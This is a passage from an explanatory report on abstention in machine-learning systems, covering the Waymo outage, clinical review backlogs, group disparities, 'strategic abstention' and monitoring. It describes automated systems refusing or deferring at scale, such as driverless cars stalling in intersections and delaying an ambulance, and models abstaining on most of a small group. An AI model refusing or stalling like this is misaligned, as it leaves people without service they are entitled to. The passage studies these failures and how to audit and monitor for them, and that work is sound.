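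The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

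Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The case is relevant even if output variance did not trigger the cars' requests for help. Asking for help was cautious for each individual car, and Waymo says it had worked in smaller outages. It failed when many cars needed the same few people, and it was not safe for cars to wait in an intersection.

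A hospital could face the same problem more slowly. Suppose its clinicians can review 100 of the 1,000 images that arrive each day. With the earlier threshold, they have time to spare when 1% of images are unfamiliar, but when half are, the backlog grows by 275 images a day. Under the hard shifts in Lawal and colleagues' tests, where weighted conformal prediction abstained on 85% of inputs, it would grow by 750. Loosening the threshold would shorten the queue, but it would let through more unfamiliar inputs just when they are most common. The hospital therefore needs a plan for adding staff or suspending the system. Neither study of human reviewers tested them with a growing queue, so reviewers could be less accurate under that pressure.

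### Groups that abstention can harm

Average selective risk can fall while the risk for one group of people rises. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain this using the margin, which equals the network's confidence when its prediction is right and the negative of its confidence when its prediction is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the system answers correctly if the margin is at least 1, answers wrongly if it is −1 or less, and abstains in between.

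For example, suppose 90% of people are in a group with a mean margin of 2, and the other 10% are in a group with a mean margin of −0.5. Within each group, the margins follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1.

| | Error rate without abstention | Error rate with abstention | Coverage with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 2.3% | 0.2% | 84% |
| Small group | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| Everyone | 9.0% | 4.0% | 80% |

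Abstention cuts the overall error rate by more than half. But the system refuses to answer for most people in the small group, and it is wrong about the rest more often than before. For symmetric distributions of this kind, Jones and colleagues prove that a stricter threshold lowers a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts below 50% and raises it otherwise.

They found similar patterns on five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five. When the task was to identify hair color in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell steadily as the threshold got stricter. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the system answered only half of the inputs, but the next-worst group's accuracy rose more, from 77% to 95%.

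One dataset contains chest X-rays that may show fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need a diagnosis, because many are still untreated. As the threshold got stricter, accuracy for these patients sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

Scores based on dropout gave similar results, so measuring weight uncertainty did not solve the problem. Training the network to minimize its loss on the worst-performing group worked better, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group. However, this training requires group labels, which developers do not always have.

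*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can increase existing disparities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) similarly argues that confidence thresholds are likely to make models abstain most often on the smallest subgroups. Its method avoids abstaining on small subgroups by making their predictions consistent with those for the broader groups they belong to.

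A higher refusal rate for one group is not always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied software that predicts how pupils will answer mathematics questions. At 80% coverage overall, the software abstained on 15% to 18% of cases for pupils in Years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for Years 9 to 11, probably because older pupils get harder questions. A separate threshold for each group could equalize the refusal rates, but the software would then answer less certain cases in the groups it now refuses most.

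### Misleading uncertainty

Deliberately altered inputs can lower an uncertainty score, so a low score does not prove that an input is trustworthy.

The operator can also misuse abstention. A lender that does not want to serve certain applicants could claim that its model is too uncertain about them, then refuse them or leave them waiting for manual review. Rabanser and Papernot warn of this "strategic abstention" in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Rabanser's 2025 thesis shows that an operator can create artificial uncertainty about chosen people while the model remains accurate, so the model's accuracy would not reveal the practice.

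Rabanser and colleagues propose Confidential Guardian, a check for confidence that is too low given the model's accuracy. If a model's confidence is 60% for a group of applicants but its predictions are right for about 95% of them, its uncertainty is not justified. An auditor can measure this gap on a reference dataset. The operator also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. The operator can therefore keep the model secret but cannot simply invent the audit results.

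The reference dataset has to include people like those the operator refuses, or the gap will not appear. A gap also does not prove bad intent, since a model can be underconfident without anyone intending it. Both of Albzour and Lam's networks were underconfident until the researchers corrected their probabilities. The check also does not cover what happens to people after a refusal, so an operator that reports its score honestly could still leave them waiting for months.

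### What to report and monitor

A deployed system needs regular measurements of its answers, its refusals and what happens after a refusal:

- **Coverage and the number of answers.** A low error rate may come from answering very few inputs. Lawal and colleagues recommend treating abstention as a result in its own right and always reporting it next to performance on the answered inputs.
- **Selective risk.** Experts should label a random sample of the answered inputs, because reviewing only the refused ones will never reveal a confident error. If 300 sampled answers contain no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.
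- **Coverage and selective risk for each group, with separate counts for each type of error.** Averages can hide a group that the system mostly refuses or often gets wrong, and a missed disease may matter more than a false alarm. Small groups need their own samples. Sixty answers without an error show only that a group's error rate is below about 5%.
- **The abstention rate over time.** A sudden rise can be the first sign of a shift, and it needs no labels. Waymo now has alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights.
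- **Waiting times and errors after a refusal.** These show whether the fallback has enough capacity and whether it makes better decisions than the network would have made.

With the earlier threshold, the expected abstention rate is $0.05 + 0.65\,\pi$, where $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs. When that share is 1%, a system with 1,000 inputs a day would abstain on about 57, and chance alone would rarely move this count by more than 15. If the share rises to 10%, the count rises to about 115, which is easy to notice. If it rises only to 2%, the system abstains on 6 or 7 more inputs, too few to detect in one day.

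A steady abstention rate does not rule out a distribution shift. In Gustafsson and colleagues' test on cell nuclei, the system kept making predictions for almost every image, even though many of its prediction intervals missed the true value. Detecting the problem would have required labels for some of those images.
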